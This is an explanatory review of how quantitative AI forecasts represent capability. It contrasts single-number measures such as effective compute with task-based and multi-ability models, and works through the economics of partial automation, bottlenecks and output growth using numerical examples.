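# One number or many tasks: how forecasting models represent AI capability

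## Background: what a forecast means by AI capability

Quantitative forecasts of artificial intelligence project a growing quantity forward to estimate when AI will reach a given level and how that will affect the economy or research. Most forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. Some instead forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that affects the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In either case, the forecaster must choose which quantity to project. That choice largely determines whether the forecast can represent an AI that is advanced at one kind of work and incapable of another.

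Revenue is the easiest candidate for a measure of AI capability. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a forecast of when AI will take over AI research, extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI companies, which was about $20 billion a year in late 2025 and growing about 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the output of the whole world economy, around the end of 2031. The forecasters give this some weight but do not build on it, because revenue trends change often and it is unclear what level of revenue would amount to AGI. They prefer to extrapolate what AI systems can do, which requires a number even though ability has no natural unit.

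### Effective compute

Forecasters most often measure AI capability by what goes into building a system. Training a modern AI system involves adjusting its internal parameters through an enormous number of arithmetic steps, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). More computation has fairly reliably produced better systems. But algorithms also improve, so the same amount of computation now produces a better system than it used to, which a raw count doesn't reflect. *Effective compute* accounts for this by multiplying training computation by the efficiency of the algorithms.

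Suppose a developer trains one system with 10²⁵ FLOP, then trains a successor with ten times as much computation and algorithms that are three times as efficient. The successor has thirty times the effective compute, or 3 × 10²⁶ effective FLOP, measured relative to the older system's algorithms. Forecasters usually express such increases in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten, and a thirtyfold increase is about 1.5 OOMs.

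Both factors have grown quickly. *GATE* (2025), the research group Epoch AI's simulation of AI automation and economic growth, cites studies finding that the computation needed for a fixed benchmark score halves roughly every 9 to 16 months. The slide deck *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* combines the two trends over the decade before it, with about 0.6 orders of magnitude a year from larger training runs and 0.4 from better algorithms, for a total of about tenfold a year.

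Effective compute is an input, while other single numbers describe outputs. A *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI completes with a stated success rate. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, which Epoch AI likens to an IQ test. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures as a start.

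Models with similar perplexity can have different capability scores. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose losses (the same measure as perplexity, on another scale) were roughly equal after pretraining, the first stage of training. Yet o3 had a capability score of 149, against 127 for GPT-4o. Lorica attributes much of that difference to reinforcement learning, a later stage that, among other things, teaches models to write code and solve science problems. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply to Pachocki, notes that pretraining loss does not depend on that later stage. A forecast based on pretraining loss alone would have put o3's capability near GPT-4o's.

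### Tasks and bottlenecks

Economists tend to describe AI capability in terms of the work AI can do. A *task* is a piece of work that an employer could in principle give to either a person or a machine. The *automation share*, written f, is the fraction of tasks that AI can do, usually weighted by economic value. Suppose a research project employs ten people on equal pay. Coding takes up the time of five, choosing which experiments to run takes up the time of two, and lab work takes up the time of three. If AI can do all of the coding and nothing else, f = 0.5, because coding accounts for half of the project's wages.

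Machines seldom take over a whole task at once. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) uses language models to give tasks from O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations, two separate scores. The first is the share of a worker's time that AI could save. The second is the share of the task that AI could complete end to end, to an acceptable professional standard, without a person redoing the work. A draft that someone must substantially revise may save hours but adds nothing to the second score. An automation share of 0.5 can therefore mean different things in two forecasts, depending on which of these shares the forecaster meant.

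Now suppose that AI does all the project's coding instantly and at no cost. The project still needs its lab work, and no amount of code can replace a missing measurement. Lab work is now a *bottleneck task*, or weak link, which limits total output because other tasks cannot make up for a shortage of it. The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily more of one task replaces less of another. When it is below 1, every task is essential, and the lower it is, the more a bottleneck limits output. Code can partly replace good experiment choice, since a team with unlimited code could run many mediocre simulations in place of a few well-chosen ones. The standard formula for combining tasks into output, the CES function, assigns a single elasticity to all of them, which does not quite fit even this small project.

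The speedup then depends partly on whether the five people who used to write the code can move to the remaining tasks, which economists call *reallocation*. If they can, ten people now do what five did before, and the project runs twice as fast. If they can't do lab work or choose experiments, the lab still has three people, and with no substitution between tasks the project runs no faster than before. *Uplift* is the factor by which AI speeds up a given kind of work. The model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) assumes full reallocation and no substitution between tasks, which gives an uplift of 1/(1−f), where f is the fraction of the work that AI does. The project's uplift is therefore 2 once AI does the coding, and about 3.3 once AI chooses the experiments too.

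### Three ways to connect capability with work

As an invented example of how effective compute relates to tasks, suppose AI can do the coding at 10²⁸ effective FLOP, choose the experiments at 10³⁰, and do the lab work, which needs robots as well as software, at 10³³.

A *threshold model* uses only the last of these figures, and predicts that transformative AI will arrive when that quantity passes a set level. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg pioneered the approach by asking when computers would match the number of operations per second that a human brain performs. In her 2020 biological anchors report, Ajeya Cotra instead estimated how much computation it would take to train something like the brain, and converted expected algorithmic progress into extra computation. The approach is appealing because it leaves only two things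 to argue about, where the threshold lies and how fast the quantity approaches it. Its forecasts can still change a lot. In 1988 Moravec forecast AGI for 2010, and in 1999 he forecast it for 2040.

A *fixed-order task model* also has one rising quantity, but as it rises, AI becomes able to do tasks one after another. The *automation curve* gives the automation share at each level of effective compute. For the project, the curve rises in steps, from 0 to 0.5 at 10²⁸, to 0.7 at 10³⁰, and to 1 at 10³³. Models of a whole economy have so many tasks that the curve is nearly smooth, and METR uses an S-shaped curve. A model is *task-based* if its output comes from many tasks, each done by people or machines. Most forecasting models called task-based have this fixed-order structure, so they still contain a single scalar. Two AI systems with the same effective compute can do exactly the same tasks,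 and nothing that happens in the model can make lab work automatable before coding.

Epoch AI acknowledges the limits of this approach. In *GATE*, tasks differ only in their complexity, and economic incentives can change when AI automates a task but not the order in which tasks are automated. The framework also "reduces algorithmic progress to a single dimension", so it cannot distinguish an improvement that makes AI cheaper at tasks it can already do from a new design that lets it do new ones. In the research project, a technique that halves the computation needed to learn programming would raise effective compute, and the model would then predict earlier automation of lab work too, even if there had been no progress in robotics. The two key uncertainties METR names behind its dates also concern the use of one number to represent many abilities: how to measure algorithmic progress, and how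 effective compute relates to the share of real tasks that AI can automate.

A *multi-ability model* gives each ability its own quantity and its own rate of progress. For example, coding might improve with practice on code, and lab skill with data from robots. The order in which tasks are automated is then an output of the model. *Capability Thresholds and Manufacturing Topology* (2026) describes factory robots by four separate indices, including dexterity and reliability, on the grounds that a robot that is 99% reliable but cannot handle soft objects has quite different economic consequences from one that can handle them but fails 10% of the time.

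*Jaggedness* is the unevenness of AI systems' abilities compared with people's. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates eight abilities for each of several systems, and finds that language and semantic memory are among the strongest and planning and object permanence among the weakest. But the profiles have much the same shape across systems and differ mainly in level. If that also held over time, one number plus a fixed profile would represent capability nearly as well as eight numbers, and the multi-ability model would reduce to a fixed order of tasks. Jaggedness alone is therefore not an argument against a single scalar, though a single scalar cannot represent abilities that advance at different rates and overtake one another.

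Some models fall in between. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* tracks coding separately from research taste, which is roughly the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. The two abilities have separate curves, but both improve as effective compute rises. METR does not separate them and treats early research taste as continuous with the planning that coding already involves.

### What AI could do, and what happens when

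An automation share normally measures what AI could do, but AI's impact depends on what people use it for. AI might be able to write all of a project's code in January while the team still writes half by hand in December, because of security rules or habit. Some forecasters narrow this gap by counting a task only if a firm could profitably hand it to AI with less than a year of engineering and reorganisation. Firms may still not automate the tasks that qualify. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* lists as a limitation that it assumes no lag between developing AI and deploying it. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), which draws on thousands of workers' evaluations of AI on labour-market tasks, reports broad progress across text-based work and stresses that this is evidence of capability rather than adoption.

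The lag may also change over time. *Position* (2026), a paper on predicting AI's effect on jobs, argues that the relation between benchmark results and performance at real work can shift quickly, and that new ways of deploying AI can suddenly increase its impact.

Forecasts can also agree on the end date but describe different paths to it. If effective compute in the research project grows tenfold a year, and we ignore any help that AI gives to its own development, compute takes five years to grow from 10²⁸ to 10³³. A threshold model and a fixed-order task model can put full automation in the same year. In the threshold model, nothing happens until that year. In the task model, if the coders can move to other work, the project doubles its speed at the start of the five years and more than triples it after two. A government or company preparing for the change would care about that difference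 at least as much as the final date.

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from doing a modest share of cognitive tasks, often set at 20%, to doing all of them. Its length depends on the *effective FLOP gap*, which is the ratio of the effective compute needed for all cognitive tasks to that needed for 20% of them, and on how fast effective compute crosses that gap. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* gives a tentative median gap of 3.5 orders of magnitude, crossed at 1.3 orders of magnitude a year, for a takeoff of about three years. Takeoff lasts half a year in its aggressive case and sixteen years in its conservative case. All three estimates assume that AI improves continuously, which is compatible with a fast takeoff. The length also depends on which tasks are counted. For example, excluding a project's lab work as physical can shorten its takeoff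 from five years to two.

Date and path interact once AI contributes to AI research. Systems that can only write code may still speed up the search for better algorithms, which raises effective compute and lets AI do the remaining tasks sooner.

### Kinds of evidence

Theory can show what follows if AI abilities are uneven or tasks are hard to replace, but not how uneven the abilities are or how hard the tasks are to replace. Simulations assign values to these quantities and produce dates. Because many of the values are educated guesses, a simulation is a better guide to which assumptions move the date than to the date. Forecasts that have been rebuilt by their makers are unusually informative, because comparing the old and new versions separates the effect of a changed structure from the effect of new data.

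Economic history shows what happened to growth when machines took over some tasks and left others to people, but no earlier machine came close to doing every task. Benchmark statistics are the most direct evidence on whether a single number can represent capability. If one statistical dimension, called a *general factor*, explains much of the variation in scores across many tests, a single number loses little information, at least about the abilities those tests cover. Coding is far easier to benchmark than lab work. Records of actual use come closest to measuring impact, but they can understate what AI can already do because they cover only what people use it for.

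## Theory: how uneven abilities decide which tasks are automated, and when

### From task requirements to an automation curve

In a fixed-order task model, each task requires a certain amount of effective compute before AI can do it, and the automation curve shows the fraction of tasks whose requirement has been met. If F(x) is the fraction of tasks that require x orders of magnitude of effective compute or fewer, the automation share is f = F(x) when effective compute reaches x. The speed of automation is the fraction of tasks that each further order of magnitude makes automatable, multiplied by the orders of magnitude that effective compute gains in a year.

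The spread of requirements therefore determines how quickly the automation share rises. Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year. If every task needed exactly 10³⁰ effective FLOP, the share would jump from 0 to 1 as compute passed that level, and the task model would be a threshold model. If requirements were spread evenly between 10²⁸ and 10³³, automation would take five years, at 20 percentage points a year. If most of them were near the middle of that range, automation would still take five years, but it would start slowly, speed up and then slow down, following the S-shape that METR uses. The effective FLOP gap measures this spread, leaving out the easiest fifth of tasks.

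*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) builds an economic model on this idea. It measures a task's complexity by the computation a machine needs to perform it, not counting the computation used in training. Its tasks are far smaller than the entries in a job description. Teaching economics, for instance, includes recalling theories, preparing slides and reading students' faces. How hard people find a task is a poor guide to how early machines will take it over. A computer can add two numbers in a single operation, but walking over uneven ground, which people do without thinking, takes a great deal of computation.

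In all of Korinek and Suh's scenarios, the frontier of what machines can do rises exponentially, so the differences come from how complexity is distributed across tasks. Complexity may have a maximum, because the human brain's computing power is finite, in which case the frontier reaches the hardest human task on a definite date. If the distribution has an endless tail instead, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year and never finish. The simulations start with 61% of tasks automated, chosen to match labour's share of income. In the endless-tail scenario, the remainder shrinks by 1% a year, so people still do about 32% of tasks after twenty years. In two others, complexity has a maximum and the remainder falls to zero, in twenty years in one and five in the other. A fourth scenario mixes the two distributions, with a burst of rapid automation followed by a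 long tail.

The figures of twenty and five years are inputs, which Korinek and Suh took from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's range for the arrival of AGI. Their model shows how much depends on the distribution, but not which distribution is right. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of arguments about growth, points out that anyone who expects automation to be slow for technical reasons must believe that tasks differ widely in the computation or data they need. Past automation is weak evidence of how widely they differ, because it reveals only the requirements of tasks that have already been automated.

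### Two abilities and one average

So far each task has had one requirement on one scale. But AI often cannot do a task because it lacks a particular ability the task needs, and improving its other abilities does not help.

Suppose AI has two abilities, A and B, each scored so that human level is 100, and both improve by 10 points a year. A reaches 100 in year 0, when B is at 70, so B reaches 100 in year 3. If 40% of tasks need only A and the other 60% need B, AI can do 40% of tasks from year 0 and all of them from year 3. The equal-weight average of the two abilities starts at 85 and reaches 100 in year 1.5. A threshold model based on that average predicts full automation at that point, 1.5 years late for the first 40% of tasks and 1.5 years early for the rest.

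Better weights don't solve the problem. Weighting the abilities by their share of tasks moves the predicted date to year 1.8, which is the correct average across tasks, but no task becomes automatable at that date. Progress that makes no task automatable sooner can also bring the forecast forward. If A improved by 20 points a year instead of 10, the unweighted average would reach 100 in year 1, six months earlier, even though B would still be at 80.

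*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) calculates an average of this kind. It tests AI systems on ten abilities drawn from a theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and gives each a tenth of the total. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, although both scored zero on storing new long-term memories. No ability can earn more than its tenth, so a system reaches 100% only when it earns full marks on all ten. In the two-ability example, a cap like this would move the date to year 3, which is right for the tasks that need B but three years late for the others. Below 100%, strengths can still offset weaknesses. The paper warns that a system could score 90% with no long-term memory, and it recommends reporting all ten scores.

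*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) recalculated the scores with averages that penalise imbalance. GPT-5 gets 58% on the ordinary arithmetic mean, 16% on the geometric mean, which multiplies scores together, and 0% on the harmonic mean, which penalises imbalance even more. The geometric mean would also be zero if Fourati had not replaced the zero for memory with a tiny positive number.

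Choosing between these averages requires assuming how many abilities each task needs. If each task needs only one, a weak ability affects only the tasks that use it, and an arithmetic mean is reasonable. If each task needs all ten, an AI missing one ability can't do any of them, and the harmonic mean is more accurate. Testing the AI more thoroughly cannot show which kind of task is common.

A forecaster could instead wait until the weakest ability reaches human level. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which proposes comparing AI systems with a sample of people on ten faculties, describes a hypothetical system that beats the human median on every one. But *On Jaggedness* (2026), an essay on uneven AI abilities, points out that worst-case performance is a lagging indicator. When abilities are very uneven, the average is far beyond human level by the time the weakest reaches it. In the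 example, A is at 130 in year 3, and AI has been able to do 40% of tasks for three years.

Whether employers can use that early 40% depends on how finely they can divide jobs. *On Jaggedness* contrasts a firm that assigns each task to a human or an AI, whichever does it better, with one that can only assign whole bundles of tasks. Suppose half of the tasks that need only A are part of jobs that also need B and can't be split. The automation share in year 0 is then 20% rather than 40%. Firms have a reason to reorganize such jobs, so the automation curve can shift without any change in AI.

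*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models firms in which each person and machine has a profile of several capabilities. In the model, copies of an AI overlap in their strengths and weaknesses, so adding more copies does not make up for what the AI does badly. Because people differ in their strengths, a well-assembled human team can outcompete an AI that is more competent overall.

### Tasks that need several abilities at once

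Answering a customer's complaint might take reading, knowledge of the firm's rules, judgement, arithmetic and tact. Suppose each of an AI system's five abilities is adequate in 90% of cases, independently of the others. All five are then adequate in 59% of cases (0.9⁵). If each is adequate in 99% of cases, all five are adequate in 95%.

| Each ability is adequate in | All five are adequate, if shortfalls are independent | All five are adequate, if shortfalls always coincide |
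|---|---|---|
| 50% of cases | 3% | 50% |
| 70% | 17% | 70% |
| 80% | 33% | 80% |
| 90% | 59% | 90% |
| 99% | 95% | 99% |

If shortfalls are independent, raising every ability from 50% to 70% adds 14 percentage points to the success rate, and raising them from 70% to 90% adds another 42. A forecaster who extrapolated from the first gain would badly underestimate the second, even if the abilities improved at a constant pace. An employer who needs 95% reliability would find nothing worth adopting until each ability was close to 99%.

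*Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023) demonstrates the effect in a small image generator. The researchers trained it on coloured shapes, then prompted it for a small blue triangle, a combination missing from its training data. The average of its accuracy on shape, size and colour rose smoothly. The product of the three, which is high only when all are right, stayed low and then rose sharply, because the generator learned colour last. The paper also gives a simple formula for a system that has probability p of acquiring each ability at each step. The chance that it has all n abilities after t steps is (1 − (1 − p)ᵗ)ⁿ. With p = 0.1 and five abilities, that chance is 1% after five steps, 12% after ten and 52% after twenty. For a single ability, it is 41%, 65% and 88%, and it rises fastest at the start.

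Requirements may also vary partly because some tasks combine more skills than others. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) derives a minimum rate of progress, at which a model that performs reasonably on single skills performs similarly on pairs of skills after a tenfold scale-up, and on groups of four after another tenfold. If the theory is right, a task that combines four skills requires at most two more tenfold scale-ups than a task that needs only one skill.

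The late surge is weaker when failures in different abilities are correlated. If all five abilities fail on the same hard cases, the task's success rate is 90% rather than 59% when each ability succeeds 90% of the time, and it rises in step with the abilities, as in the last column of the table. Automation then starts earlier and proceeds more evenly. This correlation is between one system's failures on the same cases. Benchmark statistics address a different correlation, which is whether systems that score well on one test also score well on others.

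Celis, Huang and Vishnoi (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI-Human Integration in Work*, find that correlation plays a similar role even when strengths can offset weaknesses. In their model, a worker, human or AI, succeeds at a job if the combined error across its skills stays below a limit. They prove that a small gain in average ability can sharply raise the chance of success. When the combined error is an average over many skills, independent errors largely cancel out, so nearly every attempt has about the same combined error and a small improvement brings nearly all of them below the limit. Strongly correlated errors do not cancel, so the chance of success rises less sharply with ability.

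Some evidence suggests that ordinary office work does not behave like a long chain of independent steps. If a task ten times as long had ten times as many independent steps, a 60% success rate on the short task would imply 0.6¹⁰, or less than 1%, on the long one. The worker evaluations in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* show a fall of only about 7 percentage points. The paper calls the steep pattern a crashing wave, because AI would go from nearly always failing at a task to nearly always succeeding within a short period. It calls the flat pattern a rising tide. Its sample includes only tasks that have a substantial written component and for which a language model predicted time savings. METR's work on software and research tasks found a much steeper decline, so the flat curve may not hold for AI research, which is the work that matters most to many forecasts.

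### Abilities that improve with their own data

The two-ability example takes the arrival dates of A and B as given. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, derive such dates from the data that each task generates. In their model, the productivity of machines at task i is

fᵢ × Dᵢ^η

where Dᵢ is the stock of data on the task and fᵢ is how well the task turns data into machine productivity. The exponent η, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the returns to data diminish. With η = 0.2, ten times as much data makes machines about 1.6 times as productive. Each unit of a task's output adds a unit of data, whether a person or a machine produced it, so workers gradually train their own replacements. Firms use machines for a task when machines are cheaper than people. The automation share in this model therefore measures what firms actually automate.

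The total supply of machines is fixed at first, and the outcome depends on where firms put them. When tasks are poor substitutes for one another (σ below 1), firms need more of whatever machines do badly, so they assign more machines to those tasks. The tasks then accumulate data and catch up. When tasks substitute easily, firms put machines where they are already most productive, and the leading tasks gather still more data. Farboodi and colleagues prove that automation eventually becomes complete if

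σ ≤ 1/η

With η = 0.2, the limit is σ = 5. When σ is between 1 and 5, firms favour the leading tasks, but diminishing returns to data let the others catch up. Above 5, automation remains partial forever if tasks differ enough in how well they use data. It can even reverse, with people taking tasks back because machines have become too valuable elsewhere. Bottleneck tasks thus attract the machines and data that eventually automate them, while tasks the economy can easily do without may stay with people.

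Even when automation is heading for completion, it slows down greatly. With σ below 1/η, people's share of tasks eventually shrinks in proportion to t^(−η/(1−η)), where t is time. For η = 0.2 the exponent is −1/4, so the elapsed time must grow sixteenfold for the remaining share to halve. In Korinek and Suh's endless-tail scenario, by comparison, every halving takes about 69 years. The slowdown depends on the fixed supply of machines. In a version of the model where all tasks are alike and households can invest in more machines, Farboodi and colleagues find that full automation arrives in finite time.

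Those results also assume that each task learns only from its own data. Language models transfer at least some skill between kinds of work, and the theoretical model can include such spillovers. If data from every task can help every other, directly or through a short chain of related tasks, automation becomes complete whatever the value of σ, though weak links still cause long delays. If software tasks share data freely among themselves but pass little on to the rest of the economy, machines take over software first. When tasks are substitutes, stronger links within software can postpone automation everywhere else, because they raise the value of keeping machines in software.

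Spillovers also determine how much a single number leaves out. If data from any task helped all tasks equally, machine productivity would depend only on the total amount of data, and the model would reduce to one in which tasks are automated in a fixed order. Without spillovers, two economies with the same total data could automate different tasks because they had produced different things.

The model's weakest part is probably its account of where data comes from. AI companies already hire lawyers, doctors and bankers to produce training data for tasks that AI cannot yet do. Farboodi and colleagues treat this as a temporary way to start automation. If developers can keep buying data wherever it is scarce, lagging tasks should catch up sooner than the model predicts. Their productivity formula also assumes that a system's economic value rises in a simple way as its statistical error falls,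 which they acknowledge is a substantial assumption.

### Whether intelligence can have a level at all

The examples above score each ability against a human level but differ on how to combine the scores. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that any way of combining them is arbitrary. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are so many possible goals and environments that anyone who wants a single figure must sort them into types and weight the types. Many equally plausible ways of doing this give very different results.

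A single figure could represent AI capability if a common factor lay behind all the abilities, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that there is one. People who do well on the puzzles in an IQ test may also be more widely competent, but the same need not be true of a machine with a different architecture. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence", superhuman in some respects and subhuman in others, without ever being humanlike overall.

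Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that, without a non-arbitrary scale of ability, neither human level nor a highest level is well defined. This is their reply to the objection that anything that starts below human level and ends above it must cross that level on the way.

*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), an April Fools' paper, had already parodied this kind of argument by claiming to prove that machines can never be larger than people. It argues that "human-level largeness" is meaningless because largeness might mean height, weight or volume, and any machine will be larger than people on some measures and smaller on others. *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?*, a newsletter essay, makes the same objection seriously. It accepts that intelligence has many sides and that nobody may be able to say exactly when AI crosses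 the human-level threshold, but it still expects AI to cross it, much as a growing child at some point becomes smarter than a chimpanzee.

The essay first defines AGI as the point at which AI no longer has blatant deficiencies compared with people. It then concedes that chimpanzees may still beat adult humans at a few specific things, and turns to a different standard, the power to reshape the world. A commenter disputes the first definition, expecting AI systems to keep doing some things that look very stupid, however skilled they become, and to learn to work around their weaknesses as people do. If so, AI might gain the power to reshape the world without ever meeting the first definition.

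The size analogy works when the measures agree. A cargo ship is larger than a person by height, weight and volume, so nobody needs to choose between them. The choice matters only when the measures disagree. In the two-ability example, they disagree from year 0 to year 3. Before then, both abilities are below human level, and so is any weighted average of them. Afterwards, both are above it. Arbitrary weights can therefore move the predicted date of reaching human level by at most three years. That hardly affects a forecast for the 2050s, but it could greatly change a forecast for the next five years.

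This bound disappears if one ability never reaches human level, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel think likely. The date of "human level" could then fall almost anywhere, depending on how much weight the missing ability gets, while the date for tasks that need only A stays at year 0. On their view, a forecast should name the tasks and conditions it covers. It should also give little weight to any single test, since neither one bizarre failure nor one excellent exam score is enough to show whether a system has broad competence. The reply supports a looser requirement, that the overall date be given as a range at least as wide as the gap between the first important ability to arrive and the last.

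## Theory: what partial automation does to output and research speed

Knowing when AI can do each task is not enough to predict its effect on output, because output also depends on the tasks that people still do. If AI does 90% of the tasks in an economy, output might be thirty times as high as before, three times as high, or no higher. The outcome depends mostly on how well tasks can replace one another and on whether displaced workers can move to the remaining tasks.

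### From Zeira's machines to weak links

*Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (Zeira, 1998) models inventions that save labour but require more capital. In its model, firms adopt these inventions only in countries with high productivity, where wages are high enough to make replacing workers worthwhile. The same invention can therefore raise the share of tasks that are automated in one country but not in another.

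Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, restate Zeira's model in terms of tasks. If machines do a share f of tasks and people do the rest, output is

Y = A × K^f × L^(1−f)

where A is the level of technology, K the stock of machines and L the number of workers. Income per person then grows in the long run at g/(1−f), where g is the rate at which technology improves. With g at 1% a year, growth is 1.5% when machines do a third of tasks, 3% when they do two thirds, and 10% when they do nine tenths. This does not fit the history of the United States, where growth and capital's share of income were fairly stable for most of the twentieth century even though automation continued throughout.

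Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo proposed one way to reconcile the model with history, in which research also creates new tasks for people. If new tasks appear as fast as machines take over old ones, the share of tasks that are automated and the growth rate both stay constant.

Aghion and colleagues change a different assumption, the value of σ. Zeira's formula is the CES function with σ equal to 1, and at that value enough machines can raise output to any level, even if people still do most tasks. Aghion and colleagues set σ below 1, so the tasks people do become weak links that limit output. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, credit the idea partly to Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, named after the rubber seal whose failure was enough to destroy the space shuttle Challenger, however well its other parts worked.

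Weak links also explain why automating a sector can reduce its share of the economy. The economist William Baumol observed in 1967 that sectors with fast productivity growth, such as agriculture, often make up a smaller share of the economy over time, while those with slow productivity growth make up a larger one. Growth then depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve", as Aghion and colleagues put it.

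### How much output rises

Number the tasks along a line from 0 to 1, and let Xᵢ be the amount of task i that people or machines do. The CES function is

Y = (∫₀¹ Xᵢ^ρ di)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is below 1, ρ is negative. Suppose people start by doing one unit of every task, so that Y = 1. AI then takes over a fraction f of the tasks and supplies them without limit. A very large number raised to a negative power is almost zero, so those tasks drop out of the integral, leaving only the remaining fraction, 1−f.

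If the displaced workers can't do the remaining tasks, each of those tasks still gets one unit of labour. The integral equals 1−f, and output is

(1−f)^(1/ρ)

If all the displaced workers can move, the same workforce concentrates on fewer tasks, and each task gets 1/(1−f) units of labour. The integral equals (1−f) × (1−f)^(−ρ), and output is

(1−f)^((1−ρ)/ρ)

Both exponents are negative, so output rises in both cases. As substitution becomes harder, ρ falls towards minus infinity. The exponent with reallocation then approaches −1, which gives a gain of 1/(1−f), and the exponent without reallocation approaches 0, which gives no gain.

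Computer engineers know 1/(1−f) as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that the part of a program that cannot be sped up limits how fast the whole can run. METR's model of AI research uses the same formula.

| Output relative to no automation | AI does 50% of tasks | 90% | 99% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 1/3 (ρ = −2), full reallocation | 2.8 | 32 | 1,000 | unlimited |
| σ = 1/3 (ρ = −2), no reallocation | 1.4 | 3.2 | 10 | unlimited |
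| No substitution, full reallocation (Amdahl's law) | 2 | 10 | 100 | unlimited |
| No substitution, no reallocation | 1 | 1 | 1 | unlimited |
| Threshold model | 1 | 1 | 1 | a single jump |

A threshold model thus gives the same figures as a task model in which no task can replace another and no worker can change jobs. A forecaster who uses a threshold model must either accept those two assumptions or expect AI to become able to do nearly all tasks at about the same time.

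Most of the gains come late, even when they start early. If the automation share rises steadily from 0 to 100% over five years, with σ at 1/3 and full reallocation, output is 2.8 times its original level after two and a half years, 32 times after four and a half, and 1,000 times about five months after that. A task model can therefore predict an abrupt change near the end even when automation rises steadily.

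Reallocating all displaced workers multiplies the gain by 1/(1−f) whatever the value of σ, so reallocation matters more as automation advances. The factor is 2 at 50% automation and 100 at 99%. Reallocating only some of the workers still helps. At 90% automation and σ = 1/3, output rises 17-fold if half of them can move and sixfold if only a tenth can.

Equipment, as well as people, can limit research. Suppose telescope time accounts for a tenth of an observatory's work, and AI can do everything except supply more of it. Reassigning astronomers does not add telescope time, so the figures without reallocation apply. The observatory's output rises about threefold if σ is 1/3, and not at all if nothing can replace an observation.

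### Why the gains start smaller

The table assumes that AI supplies unlimited amounts of every task it can do. When AI first becomes able to do a task, it usually can't supply unlimited amounts of it, because computing power is finite and each newly automated task needs a share. Aghion and colleagues describe the same effect for machines in general. With σ below 1, automation concentrates workers on fewer tasks, which makes them more productive, but it also spreads a fixed stock of machines over more tasks.

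The next table shows the gain at σ = 1/3 when the supply of AI is limited. For each automated task, AI does a fixed multiple of the amount people used to do. Workers either move to the remaining tasks or stay and add to what AI produces, whichever raises total output more.

| AI's output of each automated task, relative to people's before | AI can do 50% of tasks | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
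| 10 times | 2.8 | 10 | 11 |
| 100 times | 2.8 | 30 | 100 |
| Unlimited | 2.8 | 32 | 1,000 |

At 90% automation, AI that only matches the old level of output in each task raises total output 1.9-fold rather than 32-fold. With a tenfold supply of AI, going from 90% to 99% automation adds almost nothing, because the economy is short of AI rather than people. A forecast that projects only the automation share would not capture this limit.

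These figures still overstate the gains from AI because they treat it as free. Jones and Tonetti show that if machines improve smoothly, a firm switches from workers to machines when the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people. If an AI system costs as much as a worker today and its cost halves every year, the firm saves nothing at first, half the original cost after one year, and seven eighths after three.

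Each further fall in cost then has a smaller effect, because the firm spends less on the task. In the 90% column, AI does nine tenths of the tasks, but when it supplies a hundred times the old amount, it accounts for only about 8% of the value of output.

In *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025), an analysis of work and growth after AGI, a sudden advance in what AI can do causes a sudden change in the economy only if there is enough computing power to use it widely. Restrepo contrasts two extremes. If computing power is the constraint, firms automate a task only once they have enough computing power to make the switch worthwhile, and total wages rise continuously. If computing power is plentiful and firms are waiting for an algorithm, they automate the task as soon as the algorithm works. Employment in that task then falls at once, and the wages of the people who did it can jump up or down.

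Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, expect computing power to limit some tasks and algorithms to limit others. They cite an analysis of tasks that computer vision could already do. It estimated that employing people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

AI that speeds up a task without taking it over brings smaller gains as well. If AI makes a fraction f of the work s times as fast, and the steps must follow one another, the general form of Amdahl's law gives a speedup of

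1/((1−f) + f/s)

In the background section's example, coding takes half of a research project's time. A tenfold speedup of coding makes the project 1.8 times as fast, compared with 2 times if coding took no time. At f = 0.9, the same speedup makes the project 5.3 times as fast, compared with 10 times under the formula without s. That formula therefore overstates the gain more when AI does a larger share of the work.

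### When growth can explode

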